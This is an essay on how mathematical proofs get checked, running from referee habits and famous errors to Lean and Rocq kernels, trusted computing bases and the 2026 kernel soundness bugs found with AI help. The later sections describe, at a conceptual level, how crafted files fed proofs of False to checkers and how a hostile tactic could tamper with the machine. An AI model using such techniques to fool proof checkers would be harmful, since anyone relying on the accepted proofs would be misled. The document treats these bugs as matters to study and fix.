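Referees spend those hours unevenly across the pages. Many of them told Greiffenhagen that reading line by line is the wrong way to find out whether a paper is right. Instead, they look for the steps where they would have been stuck themselves. One expert opens a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from past attempts at the problem that "this is where the action has to be". Referees also grow suspicious when a theorem seems too strong for the methods used, or when the writing suddenly becomes less detailed. They give less attention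 to the parts that look routine. One referee of a 34-page paper found the first part excellent and, by his own account, "simply believed" the second.

It is sensible for a referee with little time to check only the steps that look doubtful, but this can miss errors. An author who has checked a paper will have already fixed the mistakes in the steps that looked doubtful. Any remaining mistakes are likely to be in steps that looked obvious, and if those steps look obvious to the referee too, neither person will have examined them.

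When referees raise a problem, it is usually a step they cannot follow and seldom a mistake that ruins the paper. It can take months to find out whether the author left out a routine argument or never had one. Two referees spent a summer on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One of them, Nick Katz, emailed Wiles questions, which Wiles answered easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed the flaw when he attended a course of lectures in which Wiles presented the proof, but he caught it as a referee, when his job was to stop at every step he didn't understand.

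Some of these cases never get resolved. One editor could not find anyone to give an opinion on a paper, and learned at a party that the specialists doubted the result but had not found a mistake and did not want to put their doubts in writing. More often, serious errors come out after publication, when someone, frequently the author, tries to use the theorem or prove it another way. One interviewee withdrew a paper from *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, after reading the printer's proofs and finding a mistake the referee had missed. The theorem was still true, and someone else proved it two years later.

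### Estimates of the error rate

The best-known estimate of errors in published mathematics is that half of all printed papers are flawed. Greiffenhagen traces it to 1972, when Philip Davis repeated a remark that a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, a journal that summarizes published papers, had made "somewhat in jest". The estimate is one man's impression, reported second-hand, and "flawed" might mean anything from a wrong sign in a formula that nobody needs to a false theorem.

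In 1935, Maurice Lecat listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. His list shows that errors were common among people who knew their subject. Calculating an error rate from it would require knowing how many papers he looked through, and the list leaves out every error that nobody had noticed.

Most of the editors believed that serious mistakes are rare. Greiffenhagen points out that people still tell stories about the ones in top journals, which suggests that they are unusual. But people can only tell stories about errors that someone has found, and few mathematicians look for errors in papers that nobody uses. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a sign error has already led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's 722 papers, none of which came with Lean code. That count is also only a minimum, because it was made after five weeks.

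So the literature offers no trustworthy percentage. Individual cases are more informative, because they show what sort of error gets past many readers.

### Errors that lasted

Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem stood from 1879 to 1890, even though it was not an obscure publication. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) recounts that Kempe, a barrister, had studied under the mathematician Arthur Cayley, and that J. J. Sylvester commissioned the paper for the newly founded *American Journal of Mathematics*.

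Kempe knew that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He planned to set that country aside, colour the rest of the map with four colours, and then free a colour for the missing country. If it has three neighbours or fewer, a colour is always available. If it has four neighbours in four different colours, Kempe swapped two colours, such as red and green, throughout a connected patch of the map so that two of the neighbours had the same colour. This step is correct. With five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps, and he made both at once.

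Each exchange is safe by itself because a chain of countries in the other two colours separates the patch being recoloured from the neighbour that has to keep its colour. However, the chains for the two exchanges can cross, and then the first exchange may recolour part of the chain on which the second depends. Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that Kempe's double exchange is invalid in general, but he salvaged enough of the argument to prove that five colours are always enough.

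A reader who tested Kempe's exchanges one at a time would have found nothing wrong. Using the theorem would not have exposed the fault either, because the theorem is true and nobody could have found a map that needed five colours. The editors' belief that later use exposes errors is therefore most reliable for false theorems. A flawed proof of a true theorem can survive any number of applications, until someone tries to reuse its method or rereads the argument.

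Sometimes a second reader needs only a few hours to find an error. Around 1935 the German mathematician Ernst Witt believed he had proved the four colour theorem. He and his friend Heinrich Heesch explained the proof to Richard Courant on a train to Berlin, but Courant was not convinced. Heesch found the error on the journey back to Göttingen.

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, wrote a paper that several groups of mathematicians studied in seminars and used in their own work from 1993 onward. While lecturing on the material in 1999 and 2000, he discovered that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. The lemma could not be saved as stated, but a weaker version was enough. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to the main theorem of another paper, which Voevodsky had written with Mikhail Kapranov around 1990. Simpson could not say where the proof went wrong, and Voevodsky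 did not accept that the theorem was false until 2013. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument resembles others known to be correct. He spent much of his later career on proof assistants.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was missing a part when Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete. One large case, the quasithin groups, rested on a long manuscript by Geoffrey Mason that was unfinished and never appeared in print. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved that case in 2004, in two volumes of about 1,200 pages. By then, mathematicians in other fields had been citing the classification as a theorem for two decades. The historian Alma Steingart found that much of the work had circulated in conversation, and she describes the whole community as a "sieve" that was supposed to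 separate local errors from serious ones. That arrangement works for insiders, who know which parts are shaky, but not for outsiders who read only the published announcement.

Experts can also read the same step and never agree on whether it is correct. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto in 2018 discussing the work with him, then wrote that the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper had a serious gap. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. In 2021 the papers appeared in a journal run by his own institute. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. The dispute continued after publication, and a mathematician from another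 field who wanted to rely on the result would have had to learn the theory to judge between a referee's approval and the published objection of two leading specialists.

In November 2026, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that set out to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Vakil had meant to wait another year, but on the same day Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, released a proof written entirely in Lean. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, had been reading Masullo's draft for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that about eight hours after the draft went online, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models. The episode shows how quickly a reader with other methods can add something to months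 of expert work. It doesn't show that Conrad read badly, since he may not have reached the parts with the reported problems.

### Why mathematicians want several experts

Many mathematicians will use a theorem in their own proofs without checking it only if several experts say they have checked it. Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2021) argue in *The role of testimony in mathematics* that experts validate proofs in different ways, depending on what they know and how they like to work. One expert may notice an error that another misses, so each additional expert who reports finding no errors makes a substantial error less likely.

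The Loughborough experiment supports this on a small scale. The mathematician who asked how Proof 5 defined its exponential function checked something that others had let pass. Even if she was too strict, she and one of the mathematicians who accepted the proof would together have checked more than two readers with identical habits.

The size of the benefit depends on how different the readers really are. A simple model shows how much. Its numbers are illustrative, and no study has measured them. Take 1,000 proofs of which 900 are sound and 100 faulty, and suppose that a reader catches 70% of the faulty ones and never rejects a sound one. After one reading, 930 proofs have passed, and 30 of them are faulty. A proof that has passed therefore has a 3.2% chance of containing a fault. If a second reader works independently and is just as good, 9 of those 30 get through again, out of 909 proofs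 in all, and the chance drops to 1.0%. In general, after n independent readings it is

0.1 × 0.3ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3ⁿ)

Now suppose that 10 of the 100 faulty proofs contain a shared error, one that no reader would see, perhaps because everyone in the field believes the same false lemma. Each reader alone still catches 70 of the 100, but all 70 come from the other 90. After one reading, 30 faulty proofs remain, as before, including the 10 with shared errors. The second reader catches seven ninths of the other 20 and leaves between four and five. Together with the 10 shared errors, that gives a passed proof a 1.6% chance of a fault. More readers can remove the visible faults, but the 10 hidden ones stay among 910 passed proofs, so the chance never falls below 1.1%.

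| Readers who passed the proof | Chance of a fault if readers miss errors independently | Chance of a fault if a tenth of faulty proofs fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.1% |

With one reader, the risk is the same in both columns, so we can't work out which column applies from how well individual referees perform. We would need to know whether different readers miss the same errors. By the fifth reader, the risks in the two columns differ by a factor of about 40.

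The other assumptions also affect these figures. If only half of the proofs were sound, as might be true of claimed solutions to a famous problem, a proof that passed one reading would still have a 23% chance of containing a fault, and a proof that passed two independent readings would have an 8% chance. Real readers also reject some sound proofs, or at least proofs that their colleagues accept. If each reader rejected one sound proof in ten, the chance of a fault after one reading would rise from 3.2% to 3.6%, a small change compared with the effect of shared errors.

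Different readers probably miss some of the same errors. Referees in the same field look for the same key steps and regard the same passages as routine. The author's name also influences them. Editors told Greiffenhagen that referees check established mathematicians' work less closely, at least within their specialty, and one said the process would break down if every paper were checked as closely as a new PhD's. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians assessed six arguments that the researchers attributed either to a fellow mathematician or to an undergraduate. Their evaluations of identical arguments varied with the supposed author. If all the readers check less closely because they trust the author, a mistake can get past every one of them. Voevodsky described his own case in much the same way.

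Some people who appear to have checked a proof have only relied on someone else's check. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine mathematicians and, drawing also on Weber's earlier study, identified three ways of reading a published proof: going line by line, taking it in larger modules, and relying on the authority of other mathematicians who have read it. A larger survey, *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014), put these findings to 118 mathematicians in top American departments, who largely agreed with them. Relying on earlier readers is reasonable for someone who wants to learn from a proof. But if that person later vouches for it, counting them as an additional reader means counting the first referee's check twice.

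For someone deciding whether to rely on a theorem, it helps to ask how the experts checked it as well as how many did. A specialist who read the paper line by line and another who derived the main result by a different route make a better pair than two who both studied the same page. By the same reasoning, a person and a computer might be useful checks on each other because they work so differently.

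### Five experts and a proof that Lean had accepted

The Yang–Mills proof of 2026 put experts in that second position. OpenAI had used AI to produce a proof in Lean that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. It sent the material to five experts in physics and mathematics, chaired by the physicist David Gross. The experts had not expected or asked for it, and they decided to check it before letting anyone else see it.

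Douglas, Gross and colleagues did not have to verify the steps of the formal proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), they write that for a problem like this, a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In an earlier progress report, on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues described the work as comparing the Lean definitions and problem statement with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the formal proof with the informal account of it.

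The comparison showed that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The announced result held, but people could say so only after the experts had worked out what a proof of it would have to establish. Lean would have accepted the original theorem no matter how many times it was run. In the terms of the model, this was a fault that every checker of one kind would miss but a different kind of checker could see.

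The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. This matters to readers who want to trace an idea to its source and see how well others have tested it, though it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

While the committee checked the proof in private, other mathematicians could not examine it, and many were frustrated by the wait. Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee put the first material online on 10 November with a part still missing. Two weeks later the five defended the delay. The weak theorem and the missing credits had persuaded them that a group like theirs should hold such material for a short, fixed period and then release it with an account of what it establishes. They added that a group should not set such a policy for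 itself, and that physicists should settle the matter in an open discussion.

Until that happens, they will not withhold anything. On 25 November they released all the remaining OpenAI material they had, marked each item as unassessed, and listed the problems they knew of. Anyone who wants to use one of those proofs before the committee publishes its assessment will have to check for themselves that the formal theorem matches the announced one.

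## How does a proof assistant turn a long check into a short one?

The Yang–Mills committee compared definitions and left the steps of the proof to Lean. This works because proof assistants keep the program that checks a proof, called the kernel, separate from the programs that find it. The kernel does a simple job, and someone who trusts it does not have to read the proof, even if the programs that found it are huge and full of faults.

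### From a script to a formal proof

People usually write a proof script rather than the formal proof itself. The script is a list of commands called tactics, and each tactic is a program that tries to build part of the formal proof. One tactic may do algebra, and another may search the library for a useful theorem. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, points out that the script is a set of instructions for finding a proof, not a proof itself. When the tactics finish, the kernel checks the result against the rules of the logic.

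Suppose that A implies B and that B implies C. Then A implies C. A Lean user can prove this with four commands, which assume A, apply the second implication, apply the first, and finish with the assumption. A single command that searches for the proof would also do. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, print what a kernel receives for this theorem, in the notation of their own small system. (Andrew Appel is the son of Kenneth Appel, of the four colour theorem.)

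`imp_i [p3: pf A] imp_e p2 (imp_e p1 p3)`

Here p1 is a proof that A implies B, p2 is a proof that B implies C, and p3 stands for an assumed proof of A. The rule `imp_e` takes a proof of "X implies Y" and a proof of X, and gives a proof of Y. The kernel works from the inside out:

- p1 and p3 together give a proof of B.
- p2 and that proof of B give a proof of C.
- The rule `imp_i` turns this method of getting from a proof of A to a proof of C into a proof that A implies C.

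The kernel then compares "A implies C" with the statement the user set out to prove and accepts the proof because they match. If someone had swapped p1 and p2, the kernel would have rejected the whole line, because p2 needs a proof of B but would have been given p3, a proof of A.

The line doesn't record whether a person, a search program or an AI system wrote it, and the kernel would give the same result in each case. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) makes this point about Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. Coq's tactics build an expression that a user could have typed directly, if it were not so tedious. A faulty tactic may produce an invalid proof, but the kernel then rejects it, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains.

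The kernel accepts axioms without proof. Appel and colleagues show that a user could declare a constant called `invalid` that counts as a proof of every statement, and the checker would accept it as a proof that false is true. So anyone who relies on a formal proof needs to know which axioms it uses.

### Storing the proof or guarding the theorems

*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares the two main ways that proof assistants separate finding a proof from checking it. A system meets the de Bruijn criterion if it stores the complete low-level proof, so that a small independent program can check it later. A sceptic can write that program and trust only the original system's logic.

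Lean works this way. It can export a proof to a file that a checker written in another language can read. Writing such a checker is more than an afternoon's work but within reach of a determined amateur, according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing one. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. By late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs, listed 36 of them, some of them variants of one another, in languages including Rust, Haskell and COBOL. The largest test is Mathlib, Lean's library of human-reviewed mathematics, which is 112 million lines long when exported. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of it, and the fastest checker takes about one minute.

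The other design was a response to limited memory. In 1972 Robin Milner's proof assistant, Stanford LCF, ran on a computer that could address little more than one megabyte, and complete proofs soon filled it. For the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept the theorems and discarded the proofs. Paulson quotes Mike Gordon, who compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard rubbing out the early parts of a proof to make room for the later ones.

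A system that keeps no proofs must prevent a user or a faulty tactic from declaring a theorem without proving it. Milner made "theorem" a protected type of data that only the kernel can create, so the rest of the program can pass theorems around but must ask the kernel for new ones. The kernel offers one operation for each rule of the logic. For example, one operation takes the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem "A" and returns the theorem "B", and it fails if the two theorems do not match. Every theorem in the system has therefore been proved, although nobody can inspect the proof afterwards. Isabelle and HOL Light, another proof assistant, use this design.

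The LCF design doesn't store a proof that a sceptic could check separately, so the sceptic must trust the kernel that ran. People disagree about how much this matters. In *What is a formal proof?*, on the blog Mathematics and Computation, Andrej Bauer argues that even Coq does not store complete proofs, because its files leave out large amounts of reasoning about equality that the checker has to reconstruct. He thinks storing every step would not increase confidence, but a second, independently written kernel would. Günter Rote replied in the comments that he was not comfortable trusting any single program with his proofs. He cited the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, the theorem about stacking spheres. Others had reduced that proof to a record of basic steps, about 100 megabytes when compressed, which reportedly ran much faster than the original scripts.

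Both designs benefit from having a second program confirm the result, and both allow it. The Kepler project used HOL Light and Isabelle. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), it verified the main statement again in a third system, HOL Zero.

Kernels vary widely in size. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) reports about 400 lines of code for HOL Light's kernel, while *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) gives about 30,000 for Coq's "small" kernel. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) asked other Lean users for a figure, and Floris van Doorn gave a rough estimate, warning that parts of it might be wrong.

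| Checker | Lines of code | Source |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light kernel | about 400 | *Developments in Formal Proofs* |
| Minimal checker for machine code | 803, plus 1,865 of axioms and definitions | Appel and colleagues |
| External checkers for Lean | 6,000–8,000 | van Doorn's estimate |
| Lean kernel | about 20,000 | van Doorn's estimate |
| Coq kernel | about 20,000 of OCaml and 10,000 of C | *Touring the MetaCoq Project* |

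A determined reader can get through 400 lines in about a day, but hardly anyone will read 30,000. A 30,000-line kernel is still far shorter than Mathlib's 112 million lines, and the same kernel can check the next library too. Reading the kernel instead of the proofs saves work only when there are many proofs to check. Pollack recalls a remark by J Moore, who helped create the early prover NQTHM, that for years anyone who doubted its results would have done better to read all the proofs than the program, because the program was longer.

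### Pollack's two questions

Pollack imagines someone handing you computer files and saying they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He splits the question of whether to believe this into two.

The question "Is it a theorem?" is whether the files contain a derivation that follows the rules of the stated logic. This is a formal question, so a machine can answer it. You still need a reason to believe the machine, and Pollack's preferred reason is that you have read and understood a simple checker. You judge this short program yourself and leave the long job of going through the proof to it.

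To answer "What theorem is it?", a person has to check that the formal statement means what people mean by Fermat's Last Theorem. No machine can do this, because what people mean is not formally specified. They need to read the formal statement, any assumptions it depends on, and the definitions it uses, along with the definitions behind those. They can skip the lemmas and definitions that appear only inside the proof, because the kernel has already checked that the proof uses them correctly.

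Georges Gonthier's formal proof of the four colour theorem shows how much a reader's work can depend on the way a theorem is stated. *Formal Proof* describes how his team first proved the theorem for hypermaps, which describe a map by how its edges, corners and regions connect. To be sure that this was the four colour theorem, a reader would have had to work through about 5,000 lines of "sometimes arcane combinatorics". The team then proved a version about regions of the plane. To understand that statement, a reader needs only about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers. Coq accepted both versions, but the second is far easier for a person to recognize as the four colour theorem.

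In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected that a machine-checked proof could not gain credibility gradually, as ordinary theorems do when mathematicians discuss and use them. They argued that people would have to believe it blindly or not at all. Pollack replied that a formal proof can gain credibility in much the same way, since experts can scrutinize a checker, write other checkers and run the proof again.

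He had hoped to make believing a formal proof no different in kind from believing an ordinary one, but he admitted that his approach fell short of this goal. The checker runs on a physical machine, and trusting that machine requires some knowledge of the physical world. Tymoczko had made a similar point about the four colour theorem.

### What the trusted base contains

For an exported Lean proof, the trusted base consists of:

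- the logic and the axioms, which must not allow anyone to prove a false statement
- the kernel or external checker, which must apply the rules of that logic correctly
- the compiler, operating system and hardware that run the checker
- the software that displays the statement, which must show what the checker actually checked

It is easy to forget that the display software has to be trusted too. Pollack notes that people read text on a screen while the checker works on an internal version of the formula, and a correct answer about the internal version is useless if the text shows a different formula. Someone who relies on Lean without exporting the proof also has to trust more of the system around the kernel, including the part that translates what the user typed.

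Lean has three standard axioms, and a command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. If someone has left a gap in the proof, the list includes `sorryAx`. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, any other unfamiliar name means that the theorem holds only if that assumption does.

Faults in the hardware or operating system are the easiest to guard against, since anyone can run the same check on a different machine. Pollack does not find it credible that independent platforms would make the same mistake. But a fault in the checker itself is present on every machine that runs it, so only a separately written checker has a good chance of exposing it.

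The trusted base does not include the tactics or whoever wrote the script, with one practical exception. Lean tactics can run any code, so a hostile file could tamper with the computer before the kernel checks the proof. The reference manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. For high-stakes cases, it recommends a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in an isolated environment, then runs the kernel outside it and checks that the theorem is the one the reader asked for.

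### Proving a program correct, then running it

Some proofs require too much calculation to write out every step. For the four colour theorem, Appel and Haken left the calculation to a program outside the proof. Gonthier points out that rerunning such a program is weak evidence that its result is correct, because it does not reveal the programmer's mistakes, which are the most common kind.

He put the program inside the proof instead. This is possible because Coq's kernel can compute, and treats two expressions as the same if they compute to the same value. Gonthier cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who said that one does not prove 2 + 2 = 4 but checks it. In Coq, the rule that everything equals itself proves 4 = 4. The same proof works for 2 + 2 = 4 because the kernel computes that 2 + 2 is 4, so the formal proof contains no separate steps for the addition.

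Gonthier used the same method on a much larger scale. He started from a 1995 version of the theorem's proof, which uses 633 configurations. Each one has to be reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. For the largest configurations, this involves about 20 million cases. Gonthier wrote a program, `check_reducible`, that takes a configuration and answers true or false, and he proved a lemma about it in Coq:

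If `check_reducible` answers true for a configuration, then that configuration is reducible.

After that, the proof for any one configuration was only a few lines long. It cited the lemma and had the kernel run the program and confirm that the answer was true. The 20 million cases added to the running time but not to the length of the proof. The lemma does not cover the answer false, because wrongly answering false would have left Gonthier's proof unfinished but could not have produced a false theorem.

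The team began in 2000 by verifying only part of the 1995 proof's code. They succeeded, but then had to ask whether they had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do. Gonthier decided that the only way to settle this was to formalize the whole proof, which took until 2005. The kernel would then also check that the program's answers were the ones the proof needed.

Letting a kernel compute means trusting more code. Coq's basic method of evaluation is slow, so its developers added a faster one, called a virtual machine, which Gonthier's proof uses. The virtual machine accounts for the 10,000 lines of C in the table, all of which belong to the trusted base.

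### Letting compiled code do the computing

Sometimes even that is too slow, and authors let ordinary compiled code do the calculation outside the kernel. Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality*, did this for a statement about any eleven positive numbers x₀, …, x₁₀ arranged in a circle, so that x₀ follows x₁₀:

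(x₀ − x₁)/(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/(x₂ + x₃) + … + (x₁₀ − x₀)/(x₀ + x₁) ≥ 0

They reduced the inequality to showing that two large polynomials are never negative when the variables are nonnegative. One can prove such a claim by rewriting the polynomial in a form that obviously cannot be negative. For example, x² − 4xy + 5y² equals (x − 2y)² + y², and squares are never negative. One checks the rewriting by expanding the new form and comparing coefficients.

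For the Vasc inequality, the data for the rewriting take up 54 megabytes, and the check requires more than 40,000 coefficient comparisons. An AI system, the MechMath Agent Team, wrote the Lean proof. The proof shows that the inequality holds if all the checks succeed, and the kernel verifies this implication in the usual way. To run the checks, the proof uses a tactic called `native_decide`, which compiles a checking program, runs it and, if the answer is true, adds the result to the proof as an axiom. The finished theorem depends on Lean's three standard axioms and 1,215 axioms added by `native_decide`.

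The kernel accepts each of the 1,215 axioms because a compiled program returned "true". Anyone relying on the proof must therefore also trust Lean's compiler and every place where a library swaps a definition for faster code, which might behave differently. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, complained that users were "trusting an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". An external checker has no access to that compiler and cannot repeat the calculations, so these parts of the proof lose the main benefit of the de Bruijn design. Moreira-Rosa (2025), in *About native_decide*, noted that Mathlib does not allow the tactic.

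The number 1,215 is so high mostly because of how Lean keeps its records. Until early 2026, the kernel called the compiler whenever it needed a result, and one pair of general axioms covered every call. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced that each result would now get its own axiom, which makes it easier to see where a proof relies on compiled code. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a paper about finite fields, still uses the older method to run 25 checking programs outside the kernel. Only the two general axioms appear for all 25, but the proof relies on the compiler just as the Vasc proof does.

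Anyone can repeat the calculation for the Vasc inequality without Lean's compiler, because Guo and colleagues supply two Python programs that check the same data with exact arithmetic in under nine seconds. A compiler fault that produced a wrong answer in Lean would be unlikely to produce the same wrong answer in Python. The Python programs check only the data, so the argument from the data to the inequality still depends on Lean or on a human reader.

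### Checking a few places at random

A kernel saves people from reading the proof, but it still checks every step. In theory, a verifier could read much less. A few random steps of an ordinary proof are not enough, because if one step in a million is wrong, a sample of twenty will almost certainly miss it. In 1992, computer scientists proved that one can rewrite any formal proof in a longer form, called a probabilistically checkable proof, that spreads the effect of an error throughout the text. The verifier then reads a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no proof of the claimed length, any purported proof fails at least half the time, so it has less than one chance in a million of passing twenty independent rounds.

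Mathematicians have little use for this. To produce the longer text, an author must already have a complete formal proof, and a kernel can check that directly, without the risk of an unlucky sample. If a program can check the whole of Mathlib in about a minute, there is little time to save. Random checks are also hard to pass on to others, for the reason Easwaran gave about the Miller–Rabin test. Pollack had already noted that whoever wrote the record of a check could have faked the random choices. And a reader can't learn why the theorem is true from the few symbols that the verifier reads.

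## What if the proof checker itself is faulty?

Someone who trusts a kernel instead of reading a proof is trusting a program that people wrote and that may contain mistakes. They could check the kernel with another program, but that program would need checking too.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, raise this objection to the Lean proofs among OpenAI's 722 articles. They are two of the three computer scientists who argued against machine-checked proofs in 1979, and they draw on a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix. Thompson's example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. His compiler added a secret way in when it compiled the program that checks passwords, and it added both tricks to any new version of itself that it compiled. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the compiler's source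 code, and later compilers would still contain them, but nobody could find them by reading the source.

DeMillo and Lipton conclude that anyone who accepts a Lean proof must trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system the kernel runs on. They also list the AI model that produced the argument and the software that turned it into Lean code.

The AI model and the translation software do not belong on that list. If either gets a step of the proof wrong, the kernel rejects the result, just as it would a faulty tactic. Only a reader, however, can notice a mistranslated theorem. DeMillo and Lipton also take OpenAI's withdrawal of several papers as a sign that the whole process is fragile. But the three papers that Xena reports as retracted came without Lean code, so they are evidence about proofs that no kernel had checked.

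The parts that could be faulty include the kernel, the compiler, the operating system, the hardware and the logic. On the logic, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed how to translate standard set theory into the kind of type theory that Lean uses. Werner also translated a version of that type theory back into set theory extended with axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore produce one in the extended set theory.

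DeMillo and Lipton are right to object to the claim on Lean's home page that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". No check can do that, and the regress applies equally to human readers, as Hume saw. More useful questions are how often checkers fail and whether a different check would catch the failures. People learned a good deal about both in 2026, when AI models became good at finding faults in proof assistants.

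### False proofs in Rocq and Lean

A single soundness bug can be enough to prove anything. The statement "if 0 = 1, then the Collatz conjecture is false" is true whether or not the conjecture is true, because an implication with a false premise is always true. Anyone who gets a kernel to accept 0 = 1 can therefore produce a "disproof" of the conjecture in one more step. This is why people who look for soundness bugs usually try to prove `False`, a statement that stands for a contradiction.

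In March 2026, Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to find seven proofs of a false statement in Rocq. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) traces several of Rocq's soundness bugs to the part of the kernel that handles recursive functions, which call themselves.

In July Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean with the help of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not affect people who checked proofs with comparator, the tool that runs the kernel separately.

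The next bug did affect them. The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or multiply it by three and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted the file, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

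Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explained the incident a week later in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Kiran Gopinathan had reduced the file to a short proof of `False` on 28 July and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later.

Lean users can define new types of data, including nested ones, such as a tree in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites a nested definition in a simpler form and checks that form. The rewriting dropped some parts of the definition before they were checked, so a malformed expression in those parts could go undetected. De Moura calls this a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

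Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the fault, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the parts that the kernel missed. The file had to bypass that stage and send its definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested forbidding such bypasses, but de Moura called this misguided because an attacker can get around the earlier stage in other ways, such as by altering the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions itself.

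Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel. Two of them, including the Collatz fix, repaired soundness bugs that could also mislead comparator users who didn't run another checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), published in September, describes three more ways to prove `False`, two in the kernel and one in the runtime, the support code Lean programs use while running. Selsam reported all three, and each required a deliberately constructed input.

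### Did the two checkers share a fault?

DeMillo and Lipton write that nanoda missed the false Collatz disproof because of "shared architectural blind spots". They cite Paulson, who had written only that nanoda had "somehow" failed to detect the error too.

Lean's developers give a different explanation. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but Kumar's file also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. De Moura explains that nanoda did check the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but failed to verify the name of a type in one kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar's file passed a week-old version of nanoda because that version wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never checked. The developers have an interest in defending their design,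 but they identify two separate mistakes with separate fixes, and DeMillo and Lipton offer no evidence that the mistakes were the same.

But checkers did share other faults. Nanoda accepted a false proof based on one of the September bugs. Another checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because its code for such definitions is a port of the official kernel's.

| Fault in Lean's official system | Did nanoda have it? | Did lean4lean have it? |
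|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parts of nested definitions (Collatz, July) | No, but the file used another fault | Yes |
| Six mistakes that Selsam's search found (fixed by August) | No, it caught them all | Not reported |
| Answers that depended on earlier questions (September) | No, it caught two attacks | Not reported |
| A malformed expression not rejected (September) | Yes | Believed not |
| Overflowing counter in the runtime (September) | No | Not reported |

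Two programs written by different people in different languages can therefore still make the same mistake, as two referees from the same field can. The Collatz file also shows how a proof can get past two checkers that have no mistake in common. As with independent readers, an honest author's mistake is much less likely to get past both checkers than past one, so a second checker protects very well against accidents. But someone who sets out to deceive the checkers doesn't depend on chance. They need to find one fault in each and can then try to use both in the same file, so the second checker may only add the work of finding another fault.

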